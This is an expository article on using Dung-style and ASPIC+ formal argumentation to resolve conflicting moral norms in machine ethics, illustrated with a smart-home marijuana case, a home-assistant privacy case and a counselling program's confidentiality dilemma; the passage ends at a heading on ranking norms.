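# Resolving moral conflicts in machine ethics with ASPIC-style formal argumentation

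## How arguments are built, attacked and accepted

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial systems take moral considerations into account when they act. Philosophers and engineers have pursued it for about two decades, mostly apart from research on AI alignment. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a growing convergence between the two fields on questions such as how to give a system normative principles and how to justify its actions to people whose moral outlooks differ. One approach is to give the machine explicit norms, which are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows" supplied by a person, an institution or a designer. People can read these norms, so they can dispute and amend them. A problem arises when two norms apply to the same situation and require incompatible actions.

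*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a family home with internal cameras and a system that checks the air for carbon monoxide and similar dangers. The system detects clear signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, and possession of marijuana is illegal where the family lives. The house can choose to do nothing, alert only the adults, or alert the local police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law have each supplied the house with norms, and these norms conflict on whether to alert the police.

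Formal argumentation treats a moral conflict roughly like a dispute between people. A program chains norms and facts into arguments, records which arguments attack which, compares the arguments' strengths to determine which attacks succeed, and computes which arguments a reasoner can accept together. ASPIC+ is a general framework for specifying such programs.

### The trouble with a contradiction

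In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose an engineer writes the house's norms in this logic, and the legal norms yield the sentence P, "the house calls the police", while the parents' norms yield its negation, not-P. From P follows "P, or the house locks all its doors", because an "or" sentence is true as soon as one of its halves is. Not-P rules out the first half, so it follows that the house locks all its doors, even though nobody supplied a norm about doors. Logicians call this behaviour explosion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), most standard non-classical logics are explosive too.

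A duty to call the police and a duty not to call them do not by themselves have the form P and not-P. But in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, if you ought to do something, then it is false that you ought to refrain from it. The two duties therefore imply a contradiction, from which every statement again follows. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, starts from the observation that normative conflicts seem common even though they are impossible in standard deontic logic.

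Deleting the principle is not enough, because the two duties still combine into a duty to both call and not call the police. Everything follows from that contradiction, so if one ought to do whatever follows from one's duties, one ought to do everything.

Logicians have designed systems that tolerate conflicting duties, some by rejecting explosion and others by forbidding the step that combines two duties into one. Such a logic keeps the house from drawing absurd conclusions, but it doesn't settle which duty the house should follow. An argumentation program derives both conclusions, keeps the derivations as separate arguments, and uses the conflicts between arguments to work out which can be accepted together.

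### Dung's frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced the matter to two ingredients. A framework is a set of arguments together with a relation that records which argument defeats which. On paper it is a graph, with arguments as points and defeats as arrows. The content of an argument plays no part at this level; only its arrows count. (Dung's own word for the relation is "attack". In ASPIC+ an attack is a conflict between two arguments before anyone has compared their strengths, and a defeat is an attack that succeeds after the comparison. Dung's arrows correspond to defeats in that vocabulary.)

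Dung's opening example is a dispute between two people whose countries are at war, over which government is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the other government because it does not recognise his own (argument i1). The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either, and so is itself to blame (a). He answers that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it (i2). Arguments i1 and a defeat each other, and i2 defeats a. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker has had the last word, and Dung's definitions are meant to capture why that matters.

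An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together, and a semantics is the criterion that says which sets are extensions. The definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it defeats an argument in it.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for each defeater of that argument, the set contains something that defeats the defeater.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
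- An admissible set is *complete* if it contains every argument that it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete set.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it.

In the quarrel, nothing defeats i2, so every complete set must contain it. Argument i2 also defends i1 by defeating a, the only defeater of i1. The only complete set is therefore {i1, i2}, which is also grounded, preferred and stable.

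Two arguments can also defeat each other. Dung uses the stock example of Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. Each argument defends itself by defeating the other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and both are stable. The empty set is also complete because it defends neither argument, and as the smallest complete set it is the grounded extension. Two equally strong norms with opposite conclusions conflict in the same way.

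Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred extension and exactly one grounded extension, though the grounded one may be empty. Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. A framework may have no stable extension. The smallest example is a framework whose only argument defeats itself. Its only preferred extension is the empty set, which is not stable because it does not defeat that argument.

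When a semantics yields several extensions, a reasoner can accept an argument *sceptically*, because it is in all of them, or *credulously*, because it is in at least one. A reasoner who believes every credulously accepted conclusion will believe both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not. Because credulous acceptance assesses each argument separately, the accepted arguments can conflict, and an agent that has to act must still choose one extension.

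The grounded extension has the convenience that a short procedure finds it:

1. Accept every argument that has no defeater.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Accept every argument whose defeaters all stand rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

Dung defines the same thing with a function. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that the set S defends. The procedure starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops growing. For the quarrel, F(∅) = {i2}, because an undefeated argument needs no defence. Then F({i2}) = {i1, i2}, and a third application changes nothing. For Nixon, F(∅) = ∅, so the procedure stops at the empty set. In a finite framework it always stops, since every round except the last accepts at least one more argument. Under grounded semantics, some arguments may be neither accepted nor rejected, as with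 both Nixon arguments.

### The parts of ASPIC+

A Dung framework consists of arguments and attacks between them, but Dung's theory doesn't specify how to construct either. ASPIC+ provides a way to construct both. It grew out of ASPIC, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007 and aimed to integrate the main approaches to structured argumentation. Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken, the principal developers of ASPIC+, describe it in their tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (2014) as "not a system but a framework for specifying systems".

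A designer using ASPIC+ chooses the language, rules, facts and ranking of arguments, and the framework fixes only how these combine. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) takes ASPIC+ as its baseline.

**Language and contraries.** The designer first picks a set of statements, which can be as simple as a list of basic sentences and their negations. A function then assigns to each statement the statements that are incompatible with it. Usually the incompatibility runs both ways, as with "call the police" and "do not call the police", and the two statements are *contradictories*. It can also run one way. For example, evidence that a child is ill counts against the assumption "there is no evidence that the child is ill", but the assumption is no reason to doubt the evidence. The evidence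 is then a *contrary* of the assumption. Every statement must have at least one contradictory.

**Axioms and ordinary premises.** The system starts from a knowledge base of facts, divided into axioms and ordinary premises. Axioms are certain and no argument can attack them, but ordinary premises can be challenged. The designer decides which facts are axioms, and therefore which facts can be disputed.

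**Strict and defeasible rules.** Anyone who accepts the antecedent of a strict rule, written p → q, must accept the consequent no matter what. An example is "Whoever is married is not a bachelor". With a defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, anyone who accepts the antecedent must accept the consequent only if there is no good reason against it. Norms with exceptions can be written as defeasible rules. Each defeasible rule can have a name, which is a statement in the language that means roughly "this rule applies here". The conclusion of an argument can therefore be that a given norm does not apply.

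Defeasible rules also differ from the "if ... then" of classical logic because "if P, then Q" does not imply "if not Q, then not P". Modgil and Prakken give the example that men usually have no beard. In classical logic, "if a man, then no beard" is equivalent to "if a beard, then not a man", which is absurd as a rule of thumb. The same is true of norms. We should not infer that a child behaved well from the norm "if a child misbehaves, tell the parents" and the finding that the parents ought not to be told.

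**Arguments and subarguments.** Every item in the knowledge base is an argument, with itself as both premise and conclusion. When the conclusions of one or more arguments are the antecedents of a rule, applying the rule yields a new argument whose conclusion is the rule's consequent. An argument is a tree with items from the knowledge base at the bottom and one conclusion at the top. The smaller trees within it are its *subarguments*, and by convention the whole tree also counts as one. An argument made only of axioms and strict rules, such as a mathematical proof, cannot be attacked.

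### Three ways to attack

Every other argument is vulnerable at its ordinary premises, at the conclusions of its defeasible rules, and at the application of those rules. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, define one kind of attack for each. Let A and B be arguments:

- A *undermines* B if A's conclusion is a contrary or contradictory of an ordinary premise of B.
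- A *rebuts* B if A's conclusion is a contrary or contradictory of something that B derives by a defeasible rule, either at the top or on the way there.
- A *undercuts* B if A's conclusion is that a defeasible rule used in B does not apply.

The tutorial illustrates all three kinds of attack with a story. A jogger believes that John was in Holland Park one morning. Holland Park is in London, so it follows strictly that John was in London. But John's friend Jan reports that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If the jogger's belief about the park is a bare premise, the argument from Jan's report undermines her argument. She may then support the belief by adding that she saw John there herself and that her senses are usually accurate. "John was in Holland Park" is now an intermediate conclusion, reached by a defeasible rule, and the argument from Jan's report rebuts it. It then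 turns out that John is a suspect in a robbery committed in Holland Park that morning, which gives Jan a reason to lie. This last argument undercuts Jan's by blocking the inference from "Jan says so" to "it is so", without showing that John was not in Amsterdam.

The story also shows that whether an attack counts as undermining or rebutting depends on how fully the designer has spelled out the argument. An attack on a fact is undermining if the fact is a premise, but becomes rebutting if a more detailed version of the argument derives that fact as a conclusion.

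Two restrictions limit the number of attacks. One is that an argument attacks only through its final conclusion. For example, an argument that Tweety the penguin does not fly attacks an argument that Tweety flies. If the first argument is extended with a rule that non-flying animals have no wings, the longer argument concludes that Tweety has no wings and attacks nothing in the second. Its subargument that Tweety does not fly already makes the attack. Without this restriction, every extension of an attacking argument would also be an attacker, and a rich logic would produce infinitely many.

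The other restriction is that no argument can attack the conclusion of a strict step. If the antecedents hold, so does the consequent, so anyone who disagrees with the consequent must attack an earlier part of the argument. As a result, some attacks go only one way. Suppose one argument is that a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married, so by a strict rule he is not a bachelor. Another is that he is a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor. The first argument rebuts the second, but not vice versa, because the first argument's last step is strict. An opponent would have to argue against "he is married" instead.

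### From attack to defeat

An attack records that two arguments are incompatible. Whether it succeeds can depend on their strengths. ASPIC+ takes as given a ranking of arguments, which designers usually derive from priorities among rules or premises, and says that A defeats B if one of the following holds:

- A undercuts B.
- A rebuts or undermines B at some subargument B′, and A is not strictly weaker than B′.

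This definition compares A only with B′, the part of B that it attacks, so the strength of the rest of B is irrelevant. Earlier approaches compared whole arguments, and the tutorial reports that they can accept an argument while rejecting one of its subarguments. A's attack succeeds as long as A is *not weaker* than B′. Two arguments that attack each other therefore defeat each other if they are equally strong or if the ranking doesn't compare them. If there is no ranking at all, every attack is a defeat.

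Undercuts succeed however the arguments are ranked. Modgil and Prakken argue for this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so presumably it is red, but a red light is shining on it. The light is a reason not to draw the inference, though it is no evidence that the object has some other colour. Ranking "it looks red" above the argument from the light would express a preference for drawing the inference, but the undercutter is already a reason against drawing it, so the ranking should not apply. Anyone who thinks the undercutter is wrong can attack it in turn, for instance by arguing that the light is off. For the same reason, an attack by a contrary always succeeds, since an assumption that holds only in the absence of evidence cannot outrank the evidence.

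This choice matters to a designer of moral machines because the ranking of norms does not affect whether an exception applies. The norm "in these circumstances, norm 7 does not apply" will override norm 7 even if norm 7 comes from the highest authority in the system.

Once the defeats are determined, ASPIC+ uses Dung's theory to evaluate the arguments under any of the semantics above. The definition of a conflict-free set remained open for some years. Earlier versions called a set conflict-free if no member *defeats* another. In the example of the man with the ring, if the ranking puts the argument for "married" below the argument for "bachelor", the rebuttal fails. There is no rebuttal in the other direction, so a set with both "bachelor" and "not a bachelor" among its conclusions counts as conflict-free. Modgil and Prakken hold that this definition is wrong because the incompatibility of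 two arguments does not depend on their strength. In their revised version, a set is conflict-free if no member *attacks* another, and defeats are used only to determine which arguments the set defends. Under certain conditions, the two versions are equivalent.

### The smart home, argument by argument

The three stakeholders in the marijuana case give the house eight norms, n1 to n8, and a claim by the teenager, a1. Liao and colleagues treat the resulting arguments as abstract and do not specify a formal language. The table spells out the arguments' steps as ASPIC+ rules, all defeasible.

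| Argument | Comes from | Steps | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | a child smokes marijuana ⇒ bad behaviour (n1); bad behaviour ⇒ alert the parents (n2); bad behaviour and parents alerted ⇒ no police (n3) | Do not alert the police |
| B | The law | a minor smokes marijuana ⇒ illegal behaviour (n7); illegal behaviour ⇒ police (n8) | Alert the police |
| C | Manufacturer | do good to our consumers (n4); doing good to them ⇒ do not report them to the police, unless the law requires it (n6) | Do not alert the police |
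| D | The teenager | the smoking is for a medical purpose ⇒ n7 does not apply (a1) | From the smoking one cannot infer illegal behaviour |
| E | Background knowledge | an observation indicates recreational use ⇒ the use is recreational | The smoking is recreational |

The remaining norm, n5, requires the manufacturer's product to obey the law, and it plays no part in the five arguments.

A and B have contradictory conclusions, each reached by a defeasible rule, so they rebut each other. B and C rebut each other for the same reason. A and C have the same conclusion about the police, though for quite different reasons, and neither attacks the other.

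D, by contrast, undercuts B. It attacks the application of n7, the step from the observation that the child is smoking to the duty to report illegal behaviour, without contesting the observation or the duty.

D in turn depends on the assumption that the purpose is medical, and E undermines D by attacking that assumption. In Liao and colleagues' account, this attack goes only one way. To reproduce that in ASPIC+, the designer should declare "the use is recreational" a contrary of the assumed medical purpose, treating the assumption as holding only until there is evidence against it. If the designer made the two statements contradictories, the assumption alone would attack E in return, and without a ranking E would no longer be undisputed.

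Without priorities, every attack is a defeat, so A and B defeat each other, B and C defeat each other, D defeats B, and E defeats D. The grounded procedure first accepts E, the only argument without a defeater, and therefore rejects D. It can then accept another argument only if all of that argument's defeaters have been rejected. A and C are each defeated by B, which has not been rejected. Rejecting D removes one of B's three defeaters, but A and C remain. No other argument can be accepted, so the grounded extension is {E}. From this extension, the house can conclude that the smoking is recreational but nothing about the police.

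Under the preferred semantics, the house can accept either A or B. B defeats A and C but cannot defend itself against D, so {B} is not admissible. E defeats D, so {B, E} is admissible. No other argument can be added, because A, C and D each conflict with B or E. The house can instead accept A, which defeats B, its only defeater, and thereby also defends C. E conflicts with neither A nor C, so it can be added to give {A, C, E}. Liao and colleagues report these two preferred extensions, {B, E} for calling the police and {A, C, E} for not calling them. Each extension defeats every argument outside it, so both are also stable. A sceptical reasoner accepts only E, the one argument in both. To choose between the extensions, Liao and colleagues use the values attached to the norms.

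The conflict over the police depends on the observation. Without E, nothing defeats D. The grounded procedure then accepts D at once, rejects B, and accepts A and C, so {A, C, D} is the only extension under every semantics and the police are not involved. An error in this one sensor reading therefore changes whether the system detects a moral conflict at all, which makes it more important to get the facts right.

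ASPIC+ also counts every subargument as an argument, and Liao and colleagues mention that they do not draw all of them. For example, the first two steps of A form a subargument that ends in "alert the parents". No argument in the case attacks that conclusion or anything below it, so the grounded extension contains this subargument. It also contains the first step of B, "this is illegal behaviour", because D is that step's only defeater and E removes D. Even under the most cautious semantics, then, the house should inform the parents and regard the smoking as illegal. Only the last step of each argument, whether to tell the police, remains open. This rules out doing nothing, one of the house's three original options, and leaves a choice between telling the parents alone and telling the police too.

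The manufacturer's norm n6 has an exception clause, "unless the law requires it", which the abstract version leaves inside the norm. A designer could instead make the clause a separate rule, under which n6 does not apply when there is a legal duty to report. An argument using this rule would undercut C, and the attack would succeed however highly the manufacturer's norms were ranked. C would then fall whenever the house accepted the legal duty, even in a system that ranked customers above the law.

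### A household conflict with a ranking

The smart home case ends in a tie because nothing ranks the arguments. A more recent domestic case has the same symmetrical conflict but ends in one answer. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) imagine a home assistant that knows one member of a household has secretly smoked a cigarette. The assistant is now talking to another member, perhaps the smoker's partner, and must decide whether to disclose what it knows.

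The facts go into the knowledge base as axioms: the information belongs to the smoker, the partner would receive it, and the smoker has not consented to disclosure. The moral claims are ordinary premises, so only they are open to dispute. One argument runs from the smoker's ownership of the information to a privacy concern and then, given that the smoker considers the information sensitive, to non-disclosure. The other runs from the partner's position as receiver and interest in making informed choices to disclosure. Under a further rule, the owner's consent would make the privacy norm inapplicable. This rule would produce an undercutter, but the argument can't be built because the lack of consent is an axiom.

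The two remaining arguments rebut each other. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues give each a number for how strongly the person concerned sees the relevant value as being at stake: 3 for the smoker's privacy and 2 for the partner's autonomy. An attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target, so only the privacy argument's attack succeeds. The grounded extension therefore contains the privacy argument, and the assistant keeps the secret. If both numbers had been 2, each argument would have defeated the other, and the procedure would have given the assistant no answer.

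## Writing duties, exceptions and definitions as rules

ASPIC+ leaves the choice of rules to the designer, who must first decide how to write down the moral norms a machine should follow. The simplest format is a table. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), which develops the approach behind the marijuana case, describes how an engineer could give each stakeholder a list of situations and ask for one action in each, such as alerting the authorities or the household. Anyone can fill in such a table, but it covers only the situations listed.

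A more compact format uses two tables. One links situations to features such as "threat" or "contract", and the other links features to actions. Suppose five kinds of statement make a person a threat, and four norms depend on whether someone is a threat. A single table needs twenty entries, one for each combination, while the two tables together need nine. If the designer writes the entries as rules, the first table becomes a set of definitions and the second a set of duties. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat the balance between definitions and duties as a design trade-off.

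### Three kinds of norm

A *regulative* norm imposes a duty under some condition, while a *constitutive* norm makes one thing count as another. *Constitutive Rules And Rules Of Inference* (1998) traces the distinction to the philosopher John Searle, who held that regulative rules govern behaviour that exists independently of them, while constitutive rules create new kinds of behaviour. For example, people could push pieces around a board without the rules of chess, but they could not play chess.

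Constitutive norms involve two kinds of fact. A *brute fact* is something a machine can observe or look up, for example that a woman wrote her name on a sheet of paper. An *institutional fact* holds only because some norm makes it so, for example that she has signed a contract. Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C", and the context matters because a signature on a blank sheet is not binding. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, leave out the context for simplicity and write only "X counts as Y", so a designer who follows them has to include the context in X.

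A *permissive* norm grants an exception. Standard deontic logic has no separate permissive norms, because it defines an act as permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it. That definition leaves out the permissions that somebody grants. As Pigozzi and van der Torre recount, Eugenio Bulygin observed in 1986 that when a higher authority permits an act, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. An argument must therefore include such a permission as a separate norm.

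Some legal theorists doubt that the first two kinds are separate. Duarte (2018), in *Norms on Language and the Regulativeness of Constitutive Norms*, argues that constitutive norms are also regulative because they guide action. A definition of "threat" affects what people may do to someone who fits it. An argumentation program still needs one label for each norm, because the labels determine which arguments are accepted.

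Liao and colleagues mention, as a typical exception, that a duty of confidentiality gives way when a client is a threat to herself or others. Suppose a designer builds this into a counselling program. In a session, a client tells the program that she plans to injure her brother. The designer has supplied three rules:

| Kind of norm | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Regulative | the client says something in a session | the program does not disclose it |
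| Constitutive | the client states a plan to injure someone | the client is a threat |
| Permissive | the client is a threat | the program discloses what she said |

In Liao and colleagues' system all norms are defeasible, and the program applies them in a fixed order:

1. Start from the brute facts.
2. Apply the constitutive norms again and again until they yield no new institutional facts.
3. Apply the regulative and permissive norms once to all the facts collected so far.

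The rules do not contain the word "ought". "The program does not disclose it" is a duty because a regulative norm produced it, and "the program discloses what she said" is a permission because a permissive norm produced it. The program starts from two brute facts, that the client spoke in a session and that she stated a plan to injure someone. From these it builds a silence argument and a threat argument, and then builds a permission argument on the threat argument. The silence and permission arguments attack each other because their conclusions contradict.

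### The order of strength

Which attack succeeds depends on the kinds of argument involved. Liao and colleagues, who take their approach from Pigozzi and van der Torre, rank them as follows:

- An argument for a brute fact is stronger than an argument for an institutional fact or a duty.
- An argument for an institutional fact is stronger than an argument for a duty.
- An argument for a permission is stronger than an argument for a duty.
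- Two arguments for brute facts are equally strong, and so are two for institutional facts or two for duties, unless the designer adds finer priorities (the subject of the next section).
- The ranking does not compare permissions with each other or with facts.

The permission argument therefore defeats the silence argument, but not the other way round. The only extension contains the two brute facts, the threat argument and the permission argument. The program may warn the brother, but it has no duty to warn him or to stay silent.

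In ASPIC+, a designer could have written the exception as an undercutter against the confidentiality rule. This would also remove the duty of silence, but it would not produce a permission that could justify the program's action. In Liao and colleagues' system, an argument can attack only the conclusions of other arguments, so there are no undercutters and an exception must defeat the rule through its rank.

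Another difference is that ASPIC+ lets unranked arguments defeat each other, whereas Liao and colleagues require the attacker to be at least as strong as its target, which rules out defeat between them. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu explain in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning* that this keeps permissions from clashing. For example, there is nothing wrong with norms that permit a person both to open a door and to close it, even though the door cannot be open and closed at once.

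Facts must outrank duties to prevent wishful thinking, which here means concluding that something is true because it ought to be. Suppose the counselling service also has a rule that clients ought not to be a threat to anyone. Its conclusion, "the client is not a threat", contradicts the conclusion of the threat argument. If the two arguments were equally strong, there would be two preferred extensions. In one, the client is not a threat because she ought not to be, so disclosure is no longer permitted and the program keeps her plan secret. Ranking facts above duties rules out this extension because the threat argument then defeats the argument based on the new duty.

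Pigozzi and van der Torre formalize the idea as a requirement they call realism: adding regulative or permissive norms to a system must never change its brute or institutional facts. They prove that their own system meets it under complete, grounded and preferred semantics. This holds because no argument for a duty or permission attacks an argument for a fact, so the program can evaluate the facts first, on their own, and get the same result. The proof does not cover stable semantics, which does not in general allow this separation.

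The case for ranking permissions above duties is weaker. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *From Classical to Non-Monotonic Deontic Logic using ASPIC+*, point out that a prohibition is sometimes the exception to a permission. For example, broadcasters may generally use product placement in television programmes, but not in programmes for children. In the paper's main example, a person may use her own property, including a knife, but must not commit murder. If the permission to use the knife covers every way of using it, she may murder with it as well as cut bread.

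Dong and colleagues make the step from the general permission to the particular use defeasible, and rank arguments that use defeasible rules below those that do not. The permission to cut bread is then in every stable extension, while the permission to murder with the knife is in one and its denial is in another. A sceptical reasoner therefore accepts only the permission to cut bread. Under Liao and colleagues' fixed order, if the counselling program may tell anyone about a threat but must not tell the press, the permission overrides the prohibition wherever they conflict. The designer has to narrow the permission by hand, for instance to telling the police and the person in danger.

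### Reverse defeat

A ranking can fail to resolve a conflict when the incompatibility is recorded in only one direction. Suppose the designer words the duty as "keep the session secret" and the permission as "warn the brother", and records secrecy as a contrary of warning but forgets the reverse entry. The secrecy argument then attacks the warning argument and is not attacked back, but its attack fails because a duty ranks below a permission. Neither argument defeats the other, so the program would accept both and have a duty to keep the session secret as well as a permission to warn the brother.

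Liao and colleagues close the gap with *reverse defeat*. If an argument attacks a strictly stronger one, the stronger argument defeats the attacker and every longer argument built on it. The warning argument therefore defeats the secrecy argument without attacking it. The rule changes nothing if the incompatibility runs both ways, since the stronger argument then attacks and defeats the weaker one directly. One-way entries may be deliberate. In their main example, a smart speaker overhears signs of a danger to society. Protecting the users' privacy counts against reporting the danger, but reporting does not count against privacy.

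Modgil and Prakken closed a similar gap in the case of the man with the ring by redefining conflict-free sets in terms of attacks. Liao and colleagues can keep the older definition, in terms of defeats, because they use reverse defeat. But the two systems can produce opposite results. In ASPIC+ an attack by a contrary succeeds whatever the ranking, so the same one-way entry would make the duty of secrecy defeat the permission to warn. A designer who moves norms from one system to the other needs to recheck every such entry.

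### What the program may derive

Liao and colleagues deliberately keep derivations short in the three-step procedure. They rule out three further kinds of inference, each of which sometimes gives the right answer.

Liao and colleagues exclude reasoning by cases because it complicates the system and requires more computation. If one rule forbids radios in the park, another forbids them in the classroom, and a person is in one of the two places, it seems to follow that she must not use a radio, even if nobody knows which place she is in. Excluding this inference could do serious harm in the counselling case. Suppose one rule permits disclosure if the client means to hurt herself and another permits it if she means to hurt somebody else. If she says only that someone will get hurt tonight, neither condition is established, so the program has no permission to disclose and does not disclose anything.

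For any two rules with the same conclusion, the designer can add a third rule whose condition is "either of these". Van der Torre and Villata show in *An ASPIC-based legal argumentation framework for deontic reasoning* (2014) that this repair fails when one of the cases reaches the conclusion through an intermediate step, and constitutive norms exist to supply such steps. They leave the problem open. In practice the designer can write a broader definition that counts a statement that someone will get hurt as a threat whoever the victim is, but must foresee the case to do so.

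Another excluded inference is *deontic detachment*, which derives duties from other duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre give an example in favour of it, from Roderick Chisholm, and one against it, from John Broome. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours tomorrow, and if he goes, he ought to tell them today that he is coming. Surely, then, he ought to tell them today. In Broome's example, you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It does not follow that you ought to eat heartily, because you might not exercise.

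The counselling program can run into either problem. Suppose it ought to refer the client to a human therapist and, if it refers her, ought to send the therapist its notes. If the program derives a separate duty to send the notes and the referral then falls through, it sends confidential notes to someone who is not treating her. If it never derives one duty from another, it can't prepare the notes as part of a duty it already has. Pigozzi and van der Torre compromise by deriving only the combined duty to refer the client *and* send the notes, not a separate duty to send them. Liao and colleagues forbid deriving one duty from another, so the duty to send the notes arises only once the program has referred the client.

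The last exclusion concerns definitions applied inside duties. In Pigozzi and van der Torre's example, a university requires accepted applicants to pay a fee, and paying the fee counts as being a self-funding student. It does not follow that accepted applicants ought to be self-funding, since some of them have grants. Pigozzi and van der Torre also note the opposite intuition, that if an act is obligatory and counts as a second act, the second is obligatory too. The counselling case supports this intuition. If the program had a duty to warn the brother, and warning him counts as disclosing what the client said, then it would have a duty to disclose. A program that cannot draw this inference will not detect the conflict between the duty to warn and the duty of silence unless the designer has entered "warn the brother" and "do not disclose" as incompatible.

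### An explicit "ought"

All of this assumes that the rules contain only plain statements. Van der Torre and Villata examine what happens if a designer adds an "ought" operator O, where O(p) means that p ought to be the case. They start from an ASPIC-based legal system by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, which has no such operator. In that system, every fact in the knowledge base is also a conclusion. Anyone who reads the conclusions as duties will therefore turn the fact that the client planned to injure her brother into a duty to have planned it. Prakken and Sartor avoid this by using statements whose wording already contains the duty, such as "people are forbidden from smoking", while Liao and colleagues label the norms.

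With the operator O, a norm has the form "if these conditions hold, then O(p)". Only statements under an O count as duties, so the facts are no longer included. But deontic detachment is also lost, because O(p) does not satisfy a rule's condition p. Van der Torre and Villata restore it by letting either p or O(p) satisfy the condition. This brings back Broome's difficulty, so a designer has to decide which of the two versions does less harm.

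The operator also allows a permission to be written as the denial of a duty, so "the program may disclose" becomes "it is not the case that the program ought not to disclose". Two such denials never contradict each other, so permissions are compatible without special treatment in the ranking. A fact and a duty do not contradict each other either. "The program disclosed the session" contradicts "the program did not disclose it", but not "the program ought not to disclose it".

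Liao and colleagues reply that plain statements are enough for most practical purposes and that the operator is rarely needed. One case where it is needed, they say, is a permission that creates new duties. There are also intermediate designs. Pardo and colleagues describe a version of answer set programming, a widely used rule-based method of problem solving, in which "Op" is just the name of another basic statement, with no built-in logical connection to p. They say that adding it does not change the computational complexity. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, build an argumentation system on another rule-based logic of duties, which they call simple and computationally efficient. Dong and colleagues go furthest and take their ASPIC+ rules from full modal logics of obligation and permission.

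### Dilemmas, disputed definitions and violated duties

Two norms that demand incompatible actions do not yet make a moral dilemma, because an exception may remove one of them. Liao and colleagues therefore define a dilemma by what the program accepts. For an extension E, let Obl(E) be the set of duties that its arguments conclude, and let DV be the set of options the program has to decide about. A collection of extensions contains a *moral dilemma* if it has members E₁ and E₂ such that

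- some duty d₁ is in Obl(E₁) and some duty d₂ is in Obl(E₂),
- d₁ and d₂ are both in DV, and
- d₁ is a contrary of d₂.

Suppose the law adds a duty to disclose what a client said if she is a threat. Without the permissive norm, the duty to disclose and the duty of silence are equally strong and defeat each other. This produces two preferred extensions, one with each duty, which represent a moral dilemma. With the permissive norm, the permission defeats the duty of silence and thereby defends the duty to disclose. Only one extension remains, so the dilemma is resolved without ranking one duty above the other.

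People can also disagree about what a situation counts as. Suppose the client described her plan during a role-play exercise and, under a second constitutive norm, what a client says in role play does not make her a threat. Two arguments for institutional facts now defeat each other, which again gives two preferred extensions. Liao and colleagues call this a *normative conflict*. If the law imposes a duty to disclose threats, this creates a moral dilemma, because the program ought to disclose in the extension where the client is a threat and ought to stay silent in the other.

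Without that legal duty there is no dilemma, but the disagreement still affects the outcome. The program may disclose in one extension and must not in the other. In such cases, Liao and colleagues' system recommends every duty that appears in at least one extension, so it recommends silence. They describe the system as credulous about duties and sceptical about institutional facts and permissions. An unsettled definition therefore counts against the exception, which reduces the risk of a breach of trust but increases the risk that the brother is injured.

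Philosophers disagree about whether real dilemmas exist. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite Kant's theory of norms as one that excludes them and Sartre's as one that allows them, and they see no purely logical reason to prefer either, for duties or for institutional facts. A violated duty, which is a clash between a duty and a fact, is less contentious because everyone agrees that people sometimes fail to do what they ought to do.

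Violations are nevertheless hard to formalise, because some norms, called *contrary-to-duty* norms, apply only after another has been broken. The standard puzzle is the gentle murder. A person ought not to kill, but if he does kill, he ought to kill gently. Suppose he kills, and so ought to kill gently. Killing gently entails killing, and in standard deontic logic one ought to do whatever one's duties entail, so he ought to kill. Standard deontic logic treats this duty and the duty not to kill as a contradiction.

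Liao and colleagues' system leaves out the last part of the derivation because it applies only the norms it has and does not work out what its duties entail. The brute fact that he kills defeats the duty not to kill, leaving only the duty to kill gently. Dong and colleagues' logics contain both principles behind the puzzle, so a program using these logics would have to treat "do not kill" and "kill gently" as conflicting.

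The drawback of the simpler solution is that a duty disappears as soon as someone violates it. Liao and colleagues defend this on the practical grounds that the duty may keep its force but can no longer guide immediate action. Pigozzi and van der Torre, whose system has the same result, acknowledge the opposing intuition that violating a duty cannot defeat it. For example, a person who evades taxes still has to declare her assets truthfully.

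The difference can matter a good deal for a machine. Suppose the counselling program sends a transcript to the client's employer by mistake, and a contrary-to-duty norm requires it to tell the client about any disclosure. The disclosure rightly triggers this norm, but it also defeats the duty of silence. If the designer has used one statement, "the program discloses what she said", for every recipient, nothing now forbids sending the transcript to the press. The designer can write a separate duty for each recipient and occasion, so that one breach cancels only one duty. Alternatively, the designer can use van der Torre and Villata's operator, under which the duty not to disclose the session still holds after the program has disclosed it.

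## Ranking the norms: last link and weakest link

The counselling program faces a dilemma when it has a duty to disclose a threat and a duty of silence, with no exception to either, because neither duty ranks above the other. One solution is to rank the norms, so that the higher one prevails whenever two conflict.

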